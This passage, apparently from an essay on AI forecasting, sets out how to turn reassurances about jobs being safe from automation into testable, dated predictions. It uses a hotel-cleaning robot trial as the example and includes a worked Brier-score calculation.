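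"AI forecasts are always too optimistic" describes one generation of researchers well, but applying it in 2024 would have made bad forecasts worse. "Everyone underestimates AI" may prove just as unreliable. The writer Dan Luu has checked predictions on both sides. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, he recalls finding in 2022 that well-known futurists were generally wrong in both their results and their reasoning. He then checked the predictions of Zitron, a prominent critic of AI, who had called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew by 22 per cent the next year.

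Armstrong and Sotala's advice to be much less certain about dates is sensible, because we don't know in which direction the next prediction will be wrong. Following that advice weakens reassurances more than it might seem to. Someone who lowers their confidence that a job is safe from 95 to 80 per cent still thinks it will probably survive, but their estimate of the risk of losing it has quadrupled from 5 to 20 per cent.

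### How to state a reassurance that can be scored

Suppose someone believes that hotel cleaners' jobs are safe from automation because every guest leaves a different mess. Nobody could score this prediction as stated, but the forecaster could make it testable as follows.

1. Describe the task and the trial. A robot has to clean 100 occupied rooms in hotels it has never worked in, with no remote help and no changes to the rooms.
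2. Set the standard. The hotels' own supervisors inspect the rooms without knowing who cleaned them, and at least 95 have to pass.
3. Name the missing ability, such as handling unfamiliar objects in a cluttered room, and estimate separately how likely it is to stay missing and how likely it is that the task needs it.
4. Give a probability for each of several dates.
5. Make a separate forecast about jobs, such as how many hotel cleaners the country will employ, and allow for wages, the price of robots and hotels that redesign their rooms.
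6. List other jobs that depend on the same ability, so that nobody counts them as separate successes.
7. Say what would change the forecast before the final date, and choose someone else to judge the result.

It also helps to decide in advance how much human help a machine may have. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credited AI in its headline with solving the Riemann hypothesis, while the Lean community congratulated Alpöge and did not mention AI. If two people had bet on whether AI would prove the hypothesis, both could now claim to have won.

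Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that robots will still lack the ability at the end of 2036, and a 90 per cent chance that the task needs it. That gives a 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent, chance that no robot will have passed the trial by then. The forecaster gives 95 per cent for the end of 2028 and 80 per cent for the end of 2031. If a robot first passes in 2033, the forecaster was right about the first two dates and wrong about the third, and gets a Brier score of about 0.15. Someone who had said 90 per cent for every date would score about 0.28, and someone who had said "never" would score 0.33.
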